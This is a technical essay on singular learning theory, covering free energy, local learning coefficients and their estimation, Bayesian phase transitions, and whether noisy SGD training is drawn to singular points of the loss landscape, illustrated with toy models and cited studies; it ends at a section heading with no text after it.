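The free energy, F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U), is easier to work with. A region whose free energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, so modest differences in free energy make the probabilities very unequal. If the space has three regions, with free energies of 100, 105 and 110, the one at 100 holds 99.3% of the posterior. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) therefore approximates the free energy of the whole space by the lowest free energy among its regions.

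### From volume to free energy

Let w* be the lowest point in a region, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Watanabe's theory shows that, as ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. If m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

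In a round d-dimensional bowl, the low-loss region is a ball with radius proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. The two-dimensional bowl x² + y² has λ = 1, and the valley (ab − 1)² has λ = ½ because only one direction raises the loss. The loss x²y⁴ is flatter still at the origin, where λ = ¼.

For more complicated shapes, mathematicians change coordinates so that the excess loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). This change stretches volume by a factor proportional to u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). Each coordinate u_j that appears in the loss has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. A theorem from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, guarantees that such coordinates exist for any analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near every point).

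The crossing x²y² already has this form. Both coordinates have a ratio of ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. A crossing of two valleys in a plane therefore has the same LLC as a single valley but a higher multiplicity. Some other singularities have a lower LLC than the points around them. For example, the loss (x² − y³)² is zero along a curve with a cusp at the origin. λ is 5/12 at the cusp and ½ elsewhere on the curve.

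The volume law leads directly to the free energy. After n examples, the posterior reduces the weight of any point with excess loss ε by a factor of e^(−nε), so most of a region's weight comes from points with an excess loss of around 1/n or less. Grouping the points by excess loss gives

∫ exp(−n[L(w) − L(w*)]) dw = ∫₀^∞ n e^(−nε) V(ε) dε ≈ C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

where C does not depend on n. Restoring the factor exp(−nL(w*)) and taking minus the logarithm gives

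F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

High loss lowers a region's unnormalized log posterior probability in proportion to n, the number of training examples, while a lack of volume lowers it only in proportion to log n. The prior and the exact width of the valley affect only the constant term.

This derivation treats the loss as a fixed function, whereas L_n depends on a random sample of examples. Extending it to random samples requires several assumptions:

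- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The set of allowed weights is closed and bounded, and the log-likelihood is analytic in the weights.
- The prior is positive at w*, and w* is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the region.
- All the best-fitting weights make the same predictions, and the random variation in a network's excess loss is small whenever its average excess loss is small.

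The last condition holds if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and ReLU networks can violate the analyticity assumption because they have kinks. The expansion also describes what happens as n grows while the network stays the same size.

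The LLC does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. Along the valley ab = 1, it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the valley is about 50 times more sharply curved at the second point. However, the LLC measures how easily a particular model can represent a function, so a low LLC doesn't mean that the function is simple in general. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where w is the weight, f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is ½ if f₁ is correct but only 1/16 if f₂ is, so this model favours the lookup table.

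### How much probability a crossing attracts

We can calculate the low-loss area exactly for the crossing L = x²y² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε wherever |xy| is below √ε. In one quarter of the square, this condition allows every y when x is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger x, it allows y up to √ε/x, which contributes √ε log(1/√ε). The four quarters together have an area of

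V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

This matches the general law with λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the valleys widen as they approach the crossing.

Now draw a smaller square around the crossing, containing the points where both weights are within 0.1 of zero. It covers 1% of the full square, but its share of the low-loss area is much larger:

| Loss tolerance ε | Total low-loss area | Share in the small central square |
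|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.22 | 18% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.032 | 42% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0041 | 55% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000059 | 69% |

For the tolerances in the table, the share is 1 − log 100 / (1 + ½ log 1/ε). It approaches 100% as ε goes to zero, and so does the share for any smaller square around the crossing. In the limit, then, all of the probability is concentrated at the singularity. But the share grows so slowly that it reaches 90% only when ε is about 10⁻³⁹. A posterior based on n examples mostly reflects a tolerance of around 1/n, so reaching 90% would take something like 10³⁹ examples.

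The cusp has a lower LLC (λ) than the rest of its curve, but its share of the low-loss area grows slowly as ε falls. The low-loss area near the cusp shrinks as ε^(5/12) and the area elsewhere as ε^(1/2), so the ratio of the first to the second grows tenfold only when ε falls by a factor of 10¹². Large networks can have much larger differences in λ, and these can matter at ordinary amounts of data.

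### Two competing basins

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.02 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a lower loss of 0.01 but an LLC of 60. Both have a multiplicity of 1 and the same constant term. Apart from that constant, their free energies are 0.02n + 10 log n and 0.01n + 60 log n.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 653 | A |
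| 54,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,691 | B |

The free energies cross near n = 54,500, where n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss (50/0.01 = 5,000). If these are the only two regions, B's probability rises from 1% to 99% over about 1,000 examples around that point. Researchers call this abrupt change a Bayesian phase transition.

This example also shows how a change in one region affects another. With n fixed at the crossing, each region has a probability of 50%. If a change in the data raises the loss in A from 0.02 to 0.0201 but leaves the loss everywhere in B unchanged, A's free energy rises by about 5.5 and B's probability rises to 99.6%. A's geometry also affects B's probability. If A's loss stayed at 0.02 but its LLC fell from 10 to 9, its unnormalised weight would increase by a factor of n, and B's probability would fall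 to about 0.002%.

A change in region A alters the normalising constant and so multiplies every probability outside A by the same factor. This can raise or lower the total probability of a distant region B, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of solutions within B, or the ratio of B's probability to that of a third region C.

### A test with known coefficients

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on a small version of the toy model of superposition, introduced by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, because they could calculate its LLCs. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is active at a time. The network has 18 parameters, made up of twelve weights and six biases. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and many of the important solutions arrange these arrows as regular polygons. A pentagon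 represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a higher LLC, 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias for the neglected input can vary freely, while in the hexagon all three must take particular values. The loss therefore rises quadratically in three more directions, and each adds ½ to the LLC, which accounts for the difference of 1.5.

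The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at around 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten random datasets at each dataset size, classified the samples by shape, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, the classification became unreliable, and they caution against giving much weight to the agreement there.

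This is good evidence that loss and degeneracy compete as the theory predicts, but it isn't evidence about crossings or cusps. Apart from the symmetries all the solutions share, the hexagon is an isolated minimum and the pentagon sits on a smooth, flat surface, so counting the free directions is enough to find both LLCs.

Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary SGD training, the loss paused at values that matched their classified solutions, including the pentagon, but they never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two may be too far apart or separated by too high a barrier, or that the move is just rare. The posterior can shift from one to the other regardless of the distance or barrier between them.

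### Estimating the LLC from one place

Exact LLCs are rarely available for trained networks, so researchers estimate them by sampling. They disturb the weights at random and measure the average rise in loss. In a degenerate region, many disturbances leave the loss nearly unchanged, so the average rise is small.

Lau and colleagues draw weights from a localised posterior, which is proportional to

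exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The number β, usually 1/log n, weakens the influence of the data so that the samples spread out. The number γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the trained weights w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

In a bowl, each direction that raises the loss contributes 1/(2nβ) to the average rise, so d directions contribute d/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives d/2, the bowl's true LLC. More generally, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive the approximation λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ) for the expected estimate. A multiplicity m above 1 therefore biases the estimate downwards. For the crossing on the square, with 10,000 examples and no pull, the expected estimate is about 0.39, although the true LLC is 0.5. To reduce this bias, Cullen and colleagues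 suggest repeating the measurement at several values of β and extrapolating.

Researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of examples, pulls them back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. The early steps depend too much on the starting point, so researchers discard them and average the loss over the rest. For transformers, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a variant that adapts the step size to each weight.

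This procedure is designed to describe only the surroundings of w*. At the bottom of region A in the two-basin example, an accurate estimator would give 10 whether or not region B existed. It would give 10 both at n = 10,000, where A holds nearly all of the probability, and at n = 100,000, where A holds almost none. To compare the regions, we have to find B by some other method and measure its loss and LLC separately. Weakening the pull doesn't solve the problem, because a sampler that moves into a lower-loss region mixes two landscapes and can produce a negative estimate. A pull that is too strong hides the shape of the landscape.

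Lau and colleagues checked the estimator against Aoyagi's formula for the learning coefficients of deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row and have no nonlinearity. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights, even though the largest ones used datasets of only one million examples. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that replacing a strict boundary around w* with a gradual pull toward w* leaves the coefficient unchanged.

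For nonlinear networks, the absolute values are much less reliable. Cullen and colleagues measured one trained network with different settings for the pull and the step size, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. Comparisons therefore make sense only when these settings stay the same. The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum, which complicates measuring networks partway through training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, an earlier version of their study of training stages, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates were stable throughout training if the pull was strong enough, but stability alone does not show that these estimates are LLCs in the strict sense.

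### Competing solutions during training

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used LLC estimates to study two solutions to the same problem. A transformer reads a series of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, plus noise, and predicts the next value. During training, the rules come from a fixed pool. The network can memorise the pool and work out which rules fit the series, or use ridge regression, a standard line-fitting method that also works for rules outside the pool. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but its advantage shrinks as the pool grows.

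Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on pools of 1 to 32,768 rules, and also on an unlimited supply of rules. With pools of 16 to 128 rules, the networks first came to behave like ridge regression and then switched to the memorising solution. With 362 rules or more, they kept behaving like ridge regression until training ended.

The free energy formula offers an explanation. If ridge regression has the higher loss and the lower LLC, it corresponds to region A above, so it should be more probable than the memorising solution early on and less probable later. The measurements partly supported this. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks increased with the size of the pool and overtook that of ridge regression at about the pool size where the detour first appeared. However, the estimate levelled off above 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues found surprising.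 They suggest that the trained networks may have only partly implemented the memorising solution.

They also write that the presence of the ridge solution seems to influence how the networks develop. Their evidence is that the networks' predictions, plotted over time, bend towards ridge regression on the way to memorisation. These plots show changes in behaviour, not distances in parameter space, so the same bend could appear if a network simply passed through a region where ridge regression is easy to learn, without any influence from a distant solution.

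The analogy with the posterior also clearly fails for large pools. The formula implies that memorisation eventually becomes more probable than ridge regression for any finite pool, yet the networks trained on large pools kept implementing ridge regression. They may have needed more training or more capacity, or SGD may follow a different rule. A preliminary analysis was inconclusive. Carroll and colleagues also had to use training time as a proxy for the number of examples, which no theorem justifies.

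In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but learns to answer new ones correctly only much later. The memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss, so the LLC should determine which has the higher posterior probability. Because the dataset stays the same, their relative probability does not change during training, so the posterior alone cannot explain the delay. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat the solutions' posterior probabilities and the timing of the transition as separate questions.

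They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The neurons square their inputs, which makes the geometry easier to analyse. After the networks had fitted the training data, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, even though the estimator used only training data. The total curvature of the loss also rose and then fell, but once the networks had generalised it began to rise again while the LLC continued to fall, so the two measurements were not interchangeable.

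The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive do not explain this fall by themselves. They give an LLC of between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution, and ½ × 1,024 × (3 × 53 − 1) = 80,896 for a generic generalising solution, which should have the lower LLC. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because the calculation for memorisation holds the input weights fixed and so ignores the directions in which they can vary. The generic figure also assumes that no neuron is redundant, and Cullen and colleagues note that the LLC would be lower if the network effectively used fewer neurons. It would fall below 27,100 only if the network effectively used no more than about 343 of its 1,024 neurons. The evidence that the generalising solution is more degenerate therefore comes from the measured fall.

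### Whether real datasets are large enough

Normalisation couples the probabilities of distant regions at any amount of data, but the formula λ log n holds only in the limit of large n. Dmitry Vaintrob argues that realistic networks never get close to that limit. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, the 256-weight network that learns to output zero has 128 hidden tanh neurons. Its output is a sum of standard polynomials of increasing degree, in which the high-degree terms are usually tiny. With n examples, a term that contributes less than about 1/n to the loss barely affects the posterior. As n grows, more terms have a noticeable effect, and the effective number of constrained directions rises. Vaintrob predicts that the estimated LLC grows roughly as the square of log n before it levels off, and a sampling experiment matched this prediction.

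Vaintrob takes the limiting LLC to be 64 and concludes that reaching it would require an astronomical amount of data. The figure comes from setting all 128 output weights to zero, which leaves the input weights free, and counting ½ for each output weight. The network is more degenerate where the input weights are also zero. Vaintrob concludes that this extra degeneracy does not lower the limit, but a rule in Kurumadani (2026), *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, implies that it does.

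The rule Kurumadani describes assigns the 128 input weights to the powers of x in the Taylor series of tanh, starting with the lowest. These powers are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and each takes as many weights as its exponent. The first eleven take 121 weights, and the remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the next. Half of that total, about 5.65, is an upper bound on the LLC. Kurumadani also notes that, for networks with a single input, the rule agrees with the exact values from earlier work. The rule assumes bounded inputs and Vaintrob's are Gaussian, but the volume estimate behind the bound needs only finitely many terms of the series, so the bound still applies. The limit in this example is therefore far below 64, and the claim about astronomical data would need a new calculation. The estimates still changed with n over the range that Vaintrob measured, so a single coefficient did not describe the network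 there.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a broader version of the objection. Other networks may also need exponentially large datasets, and the singularity has to be exact, so a slight change to the task can remove it. Suppose the correct output in the two-weight network is 0.001x instead of zero. The loss becomes (ab − 0.001)², and its minimum-loss set is a smooth curve that passes close to the origin without crossing itself. The share of the low-loss area that lies in the small central square then settles at about a third instead of approaching 100%.

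This example also suggests that a singularity can be a useful approximation at realistic amounts of data even if it is absent from the true limit. At tolerances well above 10⁻⁶, the low-loss region still looks much like a crossing, so the near-singularity shapes the posterior until there are roughly a million examples. The approximation works best when a clear gap separates large effects from negligible ones, but Vaintrob argues that real networks often lack one. The singular values of trained weight matrices tend to fall off gradually as a power law. According to Vaintrob, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy even to leading order.

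Defenders can also point out that regions compete according to their actual free energies, whether or not a singularity determines them. Vaintrob accepts this and regards the LLC estimator as a valuable measure of degeneracy at a particular amount of data. The disagreement is over whether the estimate describes a singularity. Vaintrob allows that it can in very small models, with perhaps 20 parameters, and in some highly symmetric tasks for linear networks and shallow quadratic ones. Much of the supporting evidence comes from these kinds of models. The toy model of superposition has 18 parameters, the estimator's main accuracy check used linear networks, and the grokking experiments used shallow quadratic networks. The regression transformers are a harder case for the theory, where the estimates show a difference in degeneracy but don't show that a singularity causes it.

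## Whether noisy training is drawn to singularities

The posterior concentrates in degenerate regions, but this does not show that training ends up there too, because the posterior covers all of parameter space at once while a training run is at one weight setting at a time. Hoogland and Sondej argued in 2023 that training does end up there, because batch noise keeps the weights moving after the loss has stopped falling and this random motion tends to get stuck at singularities. Their argument has two steps, both simple enough to check by hand.

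### A random walk on crossing rings

The first step assumes that training has run long enough that the weights move only within the minimum-loss set. Hoogland and Sondej modelled this set as two rings of nodes that share a single node, the crossing. At each tick, a walker moves to a random neighbouring node. In the long run, the walker visits each node in proportion to its number of neighbours. The crossing has four neighbours and every other node has two, so the walker visits the crossing twice as often as any other node. If three rings meet at the crossing, the walker visits it three times as often.

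This is correct, but it compares the crossing with only one of the many other nodes. If each ring has N nodes, the neighbour counts of all the nodes add up to 4N, so the crossing's share of the walker's time is 4/(4N), or 1/N. That is 10% for rings of 10 nodes and 0.1% for rings of 1,000. Running more rings through the same node doesn't raise the share, because the total grows in proportion. Hoogland and Sondej get from rings to continuous curves by letting N grow without limit, which makes the crossing's share go to zero.

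They also drew a walker close to a crossing with seven places to step to, six of which lie towards or past the crossing. This bias exists only within one step of the crossing. Farther away, the walker is equally likely to go in either direction, so smaller steps shrink the region where the crossing has any effect.

### Brownian motion in crossing valleys

The second step lets the weights leave the valley floor. Hoogland and Sondej simulated Brownian motion in a landscape with two crossing valleys. With the crossing at the origin, its formula is

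L(x, y) = a · min(x², y²),

where a sets the steepness. Opposite edges of the square join up, so the walker can't leave. They compared the result with the Gibbs distribution, in which the probability density is proportional to exp(−L/T) and the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. The simulation put much more probability near the crossing than the Gibbs distribution does.

In continuous time this can't be a lasting effect. If the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions and at all places, the weights follow

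dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(2T) dB,

where dB stands for the random increments of Brownian motion. For a density p, the downhill drift carries a flow of −p∇L and random spreading carries a flow of −T∇p. If p is the Gibbs density, then −T∇p equals +p∇L, and the two flows cancel at every point. The Gibbs distribution is therefore already stationary, whether or not the valleys cross, and an accurate simulation has to approach it eventually.

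If a simulation gives a different result, the difference needs another explanation, such as the step size or the length of the run. In a parabolic valley with curvature c, a time step of h inflates the variance across the valley by a factor of 1/(1 − hc/2), which is 2 when hc = 1. Diffusing a distance ℓ along the valley floor takes a time of about ℓ²/(2T), so a shorter run that starts near the crossing will overestimate the time spent there. Repeating the simulation with smaller steps and longer runs would show whether either is responsible.

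The Gibbs distribution doesn't even favour this crossing at low temperature. Both valleys keep the same width all the way to the origin, so a central square that contains 10% of the valley floor also contains about 10% of the low-loss area. In the landscape x²y², the valleys widen towards the crossing, and the crossing's share of the low-loss area grows very slowly as the temperature falls. For isotropic noise, this supports the objection in *My impression of singular learning theory* that weighting each point by its loss already accounts for the geometry.

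Hoogland and Sondej warned readers not to take the argument too seriously as a model of what SGD does, and said the proper approach is to ask how much of parameter space lies at each level of loss. They also noted that a walker can always leave a singularity. Their model keeps the landscape fixed, whereas in singular learning theory it changes with each new example.

### A theorem for motion along the zero-loss set

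Noisy training is fairly well understood when the valley floor is smooth. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) proves that it first approaches the minimum-loss set quickly and then diffuses slowly along it. The condition in the title requires the squared slope to be at least some fixed multiple of the excess loss. In the landscape x²y², the squared slope divided by the loss is 4(x² + y²), which approaches zero near the origin, so the theorem does not apply where the two valleys cross.

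Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, takes on the singular case. The starting point is the Langevin equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the loss on a fixed dataset and its lowest value is zero. The number β says how strongly the slope outweighs the noise. For SGD with isotropic noise, it corresponds to 1 divided by the learning rate. When β is very large, weights that start in the zero-loss set stay close to it, and the question is how they move along it.

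Larsson first sorts the points of the set by their LLC (λ) and multiplicity (m). One point is more singular than another if its λ is lower, or if λ is the same and m is higher. Points with the same λ and m form a stratum, and a bounded region contains only finitely many strata.

The proof then follows an integral, the Dirichlet form, in place of individual paths. For a function f of the weights it is

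∫ |∇f|² exp(−βV) dx,

which measures how fast f fluctuates as the weights move at random. Knowing this integral for every f is enough to determine the process. As β grows, the integral shrinks at the rate that the volume law implies. Larsson multiplies it by β^λ (log β)^(1−m) to compensate, and proves that the result converges to a similar integral over the stratum alone. This holds for functions that vary only along the stratum and are zero near any more singular one. The limiting integral defines a random motion with continuous paths inside the stratum.

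The integral over the stratum multiplies each point's contribution by a factor for the amount of low-loss volume around it, and this factor can grow without bound near a more singular stratum. The motion then drifts towards that stratum, and the drift can become strong enough to hold the weights there once they arrive. From then on, the weights follow the rule for the more singular stratum. In Larsson's picture, the weights therefore descend through more and more singular strata until they reach the most singular one accessible without leaving the zero-loss set. A singularity in a disconnected part of the set has no effect on this motion, however large its share of the posterior.

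### Equal and unequal valleys

Larsson's example is the loss

V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂),

which is zero on both axes. Suppose the weights start on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. The valley there is narrow, so x₂ jitters rapidly across it while x₁ changes slowly. Averaged over the jitter, βV equals 1/(2k₂), wherever on the axis the weights are. The slope of βV in the x₁ direction is 2k₁βV/x₁, so on average

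dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dB.

The first term is a drift towards the origin that doubles whenever the distance to the origin halves. It arises because the valley widens towards the origin, which leaves more room for random motion on that side. The drift depends only on the shape of the valley at the weights' current position, so the origin does not act on the weights from a distance.

This motion is a Bessel process. For a whole number δ, a Bessel process is the distance between a Brownian particle in δ dimensions and the origin. When δ is greater than 1, more directions lead outwards than inwards, so the distance tends to grow, at a rate of (δ − 1)/distance. The same formula works when δ is a fraction or negative. When δ is below 1, the process tends to move inwards and reaches the origin, where it stays if δ is 0 or less and leaves again if δ is between 0 and 1. Here δ is 1 − k₁/k₂ on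 the x₁-axis and 1 − k₂/k₁ on the x₂-axis.

When k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, V = x₁⁴x₂². The LLC is ½ on the x₁-axis away from the origin, and ¼ everywhere on the x₂-axis. On the x₁-axis, δ is −1, so weights that start at distance r from the origin reach it after an average time of r²/2 and can't go back along that axis. On the x₂-axis, δ is ½, so the weights wander along it forever and pass through the origin many times. In this case the more degenerate valley captures the weights, which enter it through the crossing but don't stay there.

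With k₁ = k₂ = 1, V is the landscape x²y², where the crossing differs from the rest of the axes only in its higher multiplicity. Both axes have δ = 0, so the weights stop when they reach the crossing. They reach it by time t with probability exp(−r²/(4t)), which is 78% at t = r² and 97.5% at t = 10r². This case is the closest the theory comes to what Hoogland and Sondej proposed.

The weights stay at the crossing permanently only in the limit of infinite β. At a finite β, the two valleys merge at a distance of about β^(−1/4) from the crossing, which is 0.1 for β = 10⁴ and 0.01 for β = 10⁸. The drift stops growing at that distance, and the weights eventually get out. The process is also slow, because one unit of time in the equation takes roughly 1/η² training steps, where η is the learning rate. With noise of ordinary size and a learning rate of 0.001, that is about a million steps.

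### What Larsson's theorem leaves open

Larsson proves that the integrals converge, but not that the random paths do, so the descent through the strata is only a candidate for the true limit. Joining the motions on separate strata into a single process is also an open problem. The loss must be analytic, which rules out ReLU networks. Singular learning theory describes what happens to the loss on the whole data distribution as the number of examples grows, while Larsson's limit keeps the examples fixed and shrinks the learning rate. Nobody has rigorously connected the two. Ordinary weight decay causes no difficulty because it just adds a pull towards smaller weights along the stratum.

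Larsson cites Hoogland and colleagues' measurements of transformers as part of the growing evidence that training favours singular solutions. They found that the estimated LLC changed at the same time as a network's internal structure and behaviour. A pull towards singular strata could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary learning that happens to change the degeneracy.

### Valleys with a barrier between them

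Larsson's process never leaves a connected piece of the zero-loss set. At a low but nonzero temperature, noise does occasionally carry the weights over a barrier. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long this takes for two separate pieces, A and B, that both have zero loss and whose easiest connecting route runs over a single ordinary saddle of height h. If the network has d weights, the mean time to get from A to B is proportional to

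exp(h/T) · T^(λ_A − d/2) · (log 1/T)^(m_A − 1),

where λ_A and m_A are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of A as a whole. A more degenerate valley holds the weights for longer. At T = 0.01, lowering λ_A by 1 makes the average stay about 100 times longer if the constant of proportionality stays the same. Raising the barrier by just 0.046 has the same effect.

The learning coefficient of B does not appear in the formula, so a highly singular valley does not attract weights across a barrier. It does keep them longer once they arrive. Over many crossings in both directions, these longer stays give B its larger share of the Gibbs distribution. This explains how the long-run probabilities of distant regions can depend on each other even though the motion is local. Reaching these probabilities can take impractically long, because with h = 1 and T = 0.01, the exponential factor alone is about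 10⁴³.

Wang and Zhu wanted to know how long a learned behaviour persists under further training, which could matter for AI safety if two solutions fit the training data but behave differently on other data. They point out that the mean time to a transition does not give the probability of one within a given training run. Their proof also requires isotropic noise, an analytic loss and weights that wrap around like angles.

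### How the noise of SGD differs

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, reports that SGD noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, tends to align with the curvature of the loss, and varies across parameter space. The review concludes that training is generally not well described as simple thermal relaxation.

In the two-weight network, one step of SGD on an example with input x and right output y changes a by −ηsb and b by −ηsa, where s = 2(abx − y)x. Suppose the right output is always zero, so that the minimum-loss set consists of the two axes. On either axis, the network gets every example right, so s is zero and there is no noise. A run that arrives at (2, 0) therefore stays there, whereas isotropic noise would gradually carry it towards the origin, where the axes cross.

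Random errors in the labels, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, make the weights drift along the valley. A step from (2, 0) changes only b, which moves the weights straight across the valley, but every step also multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²s². The average of s² is about 1 here, so at a learning rate of 0.01, a² − b² halves roughly every 6,900 steps. Since the loss keeps ab close to zero, both weights shrink towards zero and the run converges to the crossing. No example can move the weights from there, because a and b are both zero.

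If the target output is x plus the same random errors, a² − b² shrinks in the same way, but the loss keeps ab close to 1. A run that starts at (2, 0.5) therefore moves along the valley towards (1, 1). SGD reaches the singularity in the earlier case and an ordinary point in this one, both times because noise evens out the sizes of the two weights.

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result for continuous symmetries such as rescaling. Without noise and with infinitely small steps, training never changes a² − b², so the final weights depend on where they started. Gradient noise does change it. The effects of noise on different layers typically balance at exactly one of a network's rescaled copies, and training moves towards that copy from any starting point. In experiments on matrix factorisation,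 SGD ended up where the theory predicted, while ordinary gradient descent from the same starting point finished an order of magnitude away.

The rescaled copies have the same loss and the same LLC, so neither quantity can explain why SGD ends up at one of them rather than another. The balance point also need not be at a finite distance. If a layer normalises its output, multiplying its weights by a constant doesn't change the loss, and noise makes those weights grow without limit unless weight decay limits them. Networks that fit every example exactly may also fail to reach balance, because the noise can vanish first. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant to large language models, which have far more training text than they could fit exactly.

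### Collapse to simpler subnetworks

The origin of the two-weight network is an example of an invariant set, a set of weight settings that SGD cannot leave once it enters, whichever examples it draws. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) studies two kinds that occur in most networks. In one, all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, so the neuron has no effect on the network's output. In the other, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, so they receive identical updates and remain identical.

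Noise can draw the weights into such a set. Near it, the random part of each step is roughly proportional to the remaining distance, so each step multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so the distance shrinks towards zero in almost every run, even though the average factor is 1.05.

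This can happen even where the loss is high. Chen and colleagues consider a single weight θ with loss ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at θ = ±1 and a local maximum at θ = 0. The noise has strength ζ|θ|, so it vanishes at θ = 0. If ζ is small, the weight settles around the minima. Once ζ exceeds √2, the weight collapses to θ = 0 and stays there. A Gibbs distribution cannot concentrate at θ = 0 in this way, because its density is always higher at the minima.

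The same team looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Some layers ended training with large clusters of neurons that had nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights as one another. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects. Keeping the learning rate high for longer, even after the training loss had levelled off, also left fewer independent neurons and gave higher test accuracy once the learning rate was lowered.

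This is probably the best evidence that SGD noise favours simpler networks. Flat pieces of the minimum-loss set can meet where neurons have vanished or become duplicates, so collapse will often lead to singularities. However, the hump shows that the attraction comes from noise that fades near the invariant set, not from a large volume of low loss. The LLC is undefined at the top of the hump because that point is not a minimum.

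Noise does not always change the outcome much. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) analyse networks that only multiply matrices in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. From small initial weights, such networks learn the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first. SGD noise did not change this order and mainly affected how long each pattern took to learn. A model with noise that depends on position and direction matched real SGD better than one with isotropic noise. With exact labels, the weights settled where they would have without SGD noise, and with noisy labels their final distribution was approximately a Gibbs distribution for each pattern.

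### Slow movement and attraction

A training run can also spend a long time near a degenerate point just because the slope there is small. Without noise, a weight that starts 0.01 from the top of the hump −x²/2 takes about 4.6 units of time to reach a distance of 1 from the top. On the flatter hump −x⁴/4, it takes about 5,000. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) studies SGD with a single weight and likewise finds that the number of derivatives that vanish at such a point is crucial to how long SGD stays nearby. The point doesn't have to be a minimum, and the weight was not drawn there from elsewhere.

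Dudukalov and colleagues also show that if the noise has finite variance and the learning rate η is small, runs much longer than 1/η steps but much shorter than 1/η² settle at the minimum of the basin they started in. At a learning rate of 0.001, these bounds are a thousand and a million steps. Larsson's diffusion along the valley floor becomes noticeable only at around 1/η² steps, so many runs may end before it has much effect.

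*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* used toy landscapes with few weights to test whether long SGD runs end up distributed like the Bayesian posterior. Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Corlouer and Mace in which SGD slowed down along degenerate directions and could get stuck there, unlike a Bayesian learner. Isotropic Langevin noise did not cause this slowing. If SGD stops at the first degenerate place it reaches, its final position depends heavily on where it started, and it may never reach the more singular places that the posterior favours.

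### SGD as diffusion through a porous material

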